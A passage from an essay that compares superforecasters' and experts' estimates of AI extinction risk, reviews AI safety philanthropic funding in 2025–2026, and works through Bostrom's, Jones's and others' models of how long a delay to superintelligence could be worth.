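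According to Hadshar, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share in every case but one. The exception was in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups gave AI a smaller percentage of the $50 billion than of the $10,000 or the researchers.

The $10,000 and the researchers would be added to what the world already does, while the $50 billion would be the entire budget. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the best split of $50 billion includes $20 billion for nuclear risk and $15 billion for AI, and that the world already spends $19 billion on nuclear risk but only $1 billion on AI. Nuclear risk should get the larger budget, but the next dollar should go to AI, where more of the good projects still need money. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters had something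 like this in mind and thought AI was underfunded.

The wording may also have contributed. The $10,000 question was about "X-risk" (existential risk), while the $50 billion question was about "catastrophic risk". Superforecasters thought that AI was the most likely cause of extinction, and that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, so the two terms could have led them to different answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same group had put AI first for the $50 billion when they joined.

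These answers are good evidence that someone can give a low estimate of AI risk and still want more spent on reducing it. They don't show that superforecasters would take money from malaria charities to pay for AI safety, because the questions were only about ways to reduce global risks. They also describe what was underfunded in 2022, when AI safety received far less charitable money than it does now.

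### How much room is left for donors?

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide from the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
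| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All others listed | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The 2026 total is probably too high for AI safety in the strict sense. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes protection against biological threats and cyberattacks. The foundation's $250 million is an estimate by Manifund, and the foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November. The total also counts some money twice, when one funder gives it to another to pass on. Even if a third of the total should be excluded, charitable funding has more than doubled in a year.

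At $5,000 per life, $1.85 billion could save 370,000 people through GiveWell's charities if the price stayed the same. To match that, a year of AI safety funding at this level would have to remove about 2.3% of the extinction risk between now and 2100 on the lower estimate, or 0.24% on the higher one.

On the lower estimate, removing the entire risk would be worth about $80 billion to a donor who counts only people alive today, or 43 years of giving at the 2026 rate. Funders who kept up that rate until 2100 would spend more than the result was worth, even if they eliminated the risk. On the higher estimate, removing the entire risk would be worth about $780 billion, which leaves much more room for spending to grow.

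These comparisons are for the whole field, and some good projects may still lack money. In a funding round earlier in 2026, reviewers for grantmaking.ai, which is run under Manifund, endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects. Small donors could have helped there. But at the average grant of about $30,000, funding 91 projects would have cost less than $3 million, a tiny amount next to the budgets of the largest funders.

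Those funders seem to be running short of organisations that can use large grants. In September 2026, Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding that can exceed $200 million for the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work on existential risk from AI, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, though it had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million. More money is reaching the field, but new organisations need time to hire people and find out what works.

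Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns that AI safety funding may rise sharply, in a "funding shock", and asks how much the field could use well. The essay cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists may have about $370 billion in assets and could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If 5% of that spending went to AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion to $5 billion a year, at least doubling the 2026 total.

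Health charities may receive some of the same new money, which would raise their cost of saving a life too. Coefficient Giving gives this as its main reason for spending more on health now. It adds that powerful AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for such charity later. The foundation is therefore committing $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, the same amount it has set aside for catastrophic risks.

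A donor who counts only people alive today and accepts the superforecasters' estimate should usually give to health charities. An AI safety project would be a better choice only if it were both unusually effective and unlikely to get money from the large funders.

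## Does the lower estimate support slowing AI down, or only making it safer?

Safety research costs money, and a government or donor can compare it with other ways of saving lives. Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, some people would die waiting for the cures, and on the present-person view their deaths count as much as deaths caused by AI. A 0.38% risk of extinction could therefore justify a large research budget without justifying a moratorium.

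Many policies, such as compulsory testing before release, cost money and also keep useful systems off the market for a while. Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws against laying off workers would probably slow AI too, even if governments adopted them for other reasons.

### How long a delay is worth

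To find the longest delay that could be worthwhile, suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that waiting would remove the whole risk of extinction. The break-even delay is then

risk of extinction × world population ÷ deaths per year.

About 62 million people die each year, so the expected deaths from the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction risk equal about half a year of current deaths, and those from the experts' 3% equal about four years. Counting lives rather than years of life makes sense here because, if AI ended ageing, an 85-year-old would gain as much as a 30-year-old.

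The first assumption, that AI would prevent all deaths, favours speed. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the break-even delay becomes ten times as long. The second assumption, that waiting removes all the risk, favours delay, and the break-even delay halves if waiting removes only half the risk.

| Risk that the delay removes | AI would end all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
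|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1% | 16 months | 13 years |
| 3% | 4 years | 40 years |
| 6% | 8 years | 80 years |

(The longest delays are only rough, because more of today's people would die each year as they aged.)

Including catastrophes that leave survivors, at the minimum toll, raises the half-year to about nine months and the four years to just over five.

The lower estimate therefore rules out a long delay only if AI would bring extraordinary medical advances. Someone who expects AI to be just a useful research tool could accept the superforecasters' 0.38% and still support waiting several years, if waiting would remove the risk.

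### The danger and the benefits come together

Some of the superforecasters gave a low estimate of extinction risk partly because they doubted that AI would become powerful enough, soon enough, to kill everyone. The same doubt applies to its chances of curing ageing, so it is a mistake to combine the superforecasters' 0.38% with the benefits of an AI that ends death. Jones (2023) makes the general point in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same futures where it raises living standards enormously.

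A consistent calculation multiplies both the danger and the benefits by the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to end ageing, or multiplies neither. Suppose a superforecaster puts that chance at one in four and thinks all the extinction risk comes from that case. The risk given such an AI is then 0.38% ÷ 0.25, or about 1.5%, and the break-even delay is two years rather than six months. If the chance is one in ten, the risk is 3.8% and the delay is five years.

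The forecasts that assumed AGI by 2070 give another estimate of the delay. The superforecasters' 1% extinction risk corresponds to 16 months, and the experts' 6% to eight years. Even these delays may be too short, because an AI that can replace human workers could be much less powerful, and so less dangerous, than one that can end ageing.

A minister deciding whether to slow development of the most advanced systems should use the conditional figures. By the time the decision matters, it will be fairly clear that AI will be powerful, so the part of the superforecasters' optimism that came from doubting this will no longer apply.

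### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because a roulette player can put the gun down and live, whereas everyone alive now will die of something, most of them within a few decades.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

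(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The general condition, which also allows for changes in the quality of life, is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the value of a year of life before and after.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. But the tournament's risk estimates are much lower, so smaller gains would justify taking those risks. By the same formula, a 0.38% risk is worth taking if AI would add eight weeks to the average person's life, and a 3% risk if it would add 15 months.

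This is a good argument on the present-person view against giving up advanced AI forever, but a weak argument against slowing down, because someone can accept the risk of building it and still want to wait until the risk is lower.

### When to operate

Bostrom's second model lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk today is *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that gives people the longest average lives is

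*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 1% risk today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
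| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If it is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, people die during a wait that barely improves safety.

Discounting lengthens the best delay, because most of the benefit is centuries of extra life, which then count for less. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, it raises the delay from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, discounting also makes people want the better life sooner, and in the second case the best delay falls back to zero. At a 1% risk,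 discounting makes no difference unless safety work removes nearly all of the danger within a year.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Accounting for this preference makes waiting more attractive, though only slightly when the risk from AI is low.

### A death rate three times too high

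The model makes delay look more harmful than it is. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 of them dies every year, whatever their age. That would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the 62 million who actually die. Because deaths are concentrated among the old, fewer people alive today would die during a short delay than the model predicts, and more would die several decades from now.

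Putting the actual death rate of 0.75% a year into the same formula considerably lowers the rate of safety progress needed to make a short wait worthwhile:

| Risk today | Yearly progress needed, Bostrom's death rate | Yearly progress needed, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1% (superforecasters, given AGI) | 91% | 49% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 54% | 20% |
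| 6% (AI experts, given AGI) | 32% | 10% |

If the extinction risk is 0.38%, safety work would have to remove five-sixths of it in a year to justify a year's delay, which seems unlikely while researchers still disagree about what the danger is. At 3%, removing a fifth would be enough, which may be achievable, and at 6% the requirement is modest. The choice between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts' matters more for slowing AI than for most decisions about research budgets, because the harm from each extra year of delay depends on the death rate and is greater than the superforecasters' entire risk.

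How long a delay is worth accepting also depends on age. A 30-year-old with a 95% chance of living to 50 has an average chance of dying of about 0.25% a year over that time. For them, removing a 0.38% risk of extinction justifies a wait of about a year and a half, and removing a 3% risk justifies about 12 years. Someone who is 85 or has terminal cancer might not want to wait even a month. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain.

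### Hurry, then pause

Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it, watch how it fails and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a short burst of rapid safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In most of his examples, safety work before AGI removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then falls to 25% for the following year, then drops back. The best plan is often to pause for as long as the rapid progress lasts. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. With 5%, it is never more than 3.6 months, and with 1%, pausing is not the best plan in any scenario.

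If people could also speed up progress toward AGI, doing so would often be best. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the starting risk is 20%. The best launch date is then 1.3 years from now, because rushing to AGI brings forward both the benefits and the period of fast safety work. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take more time before launching it.

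Only the first half of that advice survives at the superforecasters' level of risk if one uses his death rate. With the actual death rate, and counting only length of life, the same burst of progress gives these results for a system that is ready now:

- At 0.38%, no pause.
- At 1% or 3%, a pause of three and a half months.
- At 6%, a pause of 1.3 years.

A pause of a few months before releasing a very powerful system is therefore reasonable even for someone who agrees with the superforecasters, as long as they use the superforecasters' estimate for a world with AGI. However, the case for hurrying depends entirely on guesses about the rates of safety progress. If having the system doesn't help safety research much, rushing to build it gives up years of research for little benefit.

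Bostrom also argues that if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, it is better to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones than to set a launch date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch if the results are bad.

### Pauses that go wrong

These calculations assume one person can set the launch date. But a pause could move AI development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous leap in AI when it ends. A pause that comes too early could use up the public's patience before a pause is needed, and a temporary one could become permanent.

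Bostrom thinks the safest kind of slowdown is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra care. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of pushing the work into the military. An international ban could avoid some of that risk, but countries might cheat, and the body that enforces the ban could become oppressive.

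The lower the original risk, the more these side effects matter. Take a pause that removes half of the danger from AI but adds 0.2 percentage points through a more secretive arms race. On the experts' 3%, it still reduces the risk to 1.7%. On the superforecasters' 0.38%, it raises the risk slightly, to 0.39%, before anyone counts the deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. (The numbers are invented.)

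### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Jones had earlier approached the question through economic growth. In the first of two models, society uses an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile if

growth from AI ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, which gives a value of six. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them, so at some point it is best to stop.

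When to stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with *γ*. At *γ* = 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of one in three. At *γ* = 2, where well-being has an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start.

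The tournament's average yearly risks are far lower, at about one in 20,000 for the superforecasters and one in 2,500 for the experts. By Jones's rule, AI would have to add only 0.03 percentage points to yearly growth to justify the superforecasters' risk, and 0.24 points to justify the experts'.

His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting:

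| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve anyone's life. Longer life justifies far more risk, because people would be risking life to gain more of it.

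The superforecasters' 0.38% and their 1% given AGI are both below every figure in the table. The experts' 3% exceeds the table's figure only in the two cases where *γ* is 3 and AI does nothing for health. Jones's results therefore agree with Bostrom's on the main point, that neither tournament figure justifies permanently giving up advanced AI if it would bring large medical benefits.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he says waiting may be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, explores adding this option and others. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code had missed the best answers, and some pauses were worthwhile after all.

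### The longtermist answer

Bostrom is better known for the opposite conclusion. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that, when everyone who might ever live is counted, even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In the newer paper, he deliberately leaves out possible future people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes another Bostrom paper, from 2013, which claims that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies at least ten quadrillion future lives. Under the same break-even formula, multiplying by 0.38% gives 38 trillion lives. At 62 million deaths a year, a delay would have to last about 600,000 years for that many people to die.

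Other estimates are larger still. *It's good to create happy people* mentions a possible future population of 10⁵² and a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in which each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected total.

A longtermist still can't wait 600,000 years, because something else might destroy humanity first. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, which leaves roughly 0.6 percentage points for causes other than AI, or about one in 13,000 a year. If safe AI would end those other dangers, each year of delay adds that much risk, so removing a 0.38% risk from AI would justify a delay of nearly 50 years. The figure is rough because it comes from subtracting one median from another, but it is about 100 times the half-year justified on the present-person view.

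Jones reaches a similar result, with one exception. If AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives, the risk worth accepting falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. But if AI would halve the death rate for every later generation too, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in his example. It rises that high because the only alternative to accepting AI now in his model is never having it. A longtermist who can wait for a safer version has no reason to accept that risk.

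The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future is worth as much as these calculations imply, because they depend on humanity surviving for a very long time. If the risk of extinction is 1% in this century and every later one, humanity can expect to last about another 100 centuries, not millions of years. Removing 0.38 percentage points from this century's risk would then add 0.38% of that, or about 38 years of human history. This is well worth having, but it is worth far less than 38 trillion lives. The total is that large only if the danger is temporary and later centuries are thousands of times safer.

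A higher constant risk makes the future worth less. If the risk were 20% a century, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, and removing the same 0.38 points would add only about two years. To claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, people who think the world is very dangerous must also argue that the danger will soon pass.

Longtermism and the view that only people alive now count both support safety work that costs only money, if it is effective enough, and both can support a short pause just before the release of a powerful system. Neither supports a delay that leaves the risk unchanged. On the superforecasters' figures, a longtermist can accept a delay of several years or decades, but someone who counts only people alive now usually can't.

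### Do people want this bargain?

Häggström accepts that superintelligence could radically extend life, but he is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it considers only people alive today, and says Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the results mere implications of one moral view. Bostrom chose to publish this analysis now and leave the one about humanity's survival for later, and politicians or AI executives may use the paper to argue for faster AI development.

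Häggström also thinks the model is wrong about how much risk living people would accept. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd, and would certainly not answer 20% or 95%. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk, but the paper never mentions consent.

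The objection that people have not consented to the risk applies even at 0.38%. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused does wrong, however good the odds and whether or not the patient survives. But the objection doesn't settle how fast AI should advance, because people who die waiting for its benefits have not consented to a delay either.

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He admits that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. He also says he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible ethical view.

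Another reader doubts that most people care much about the distant future. The reader cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when the question was asked in its simplest form. But people who care little about the year 10,000 can still be horrified by the idea that nobody will be alive in 2100.

Even a moderate concern of this kind changes the answer. A person might count the end of humanity as a further harm, in addition to the deaths of everyone alive. If they think this harm is as bad as those deaths, the break-even delay in the extreme case, where AI would end all deaths, doubles to one year on the lower estimate and eight on the higher. If they think it is nine times as bad, the delays become five years and 40. This person need not be a longtermist and could accept the superforecasters' 0.38% unchanged.
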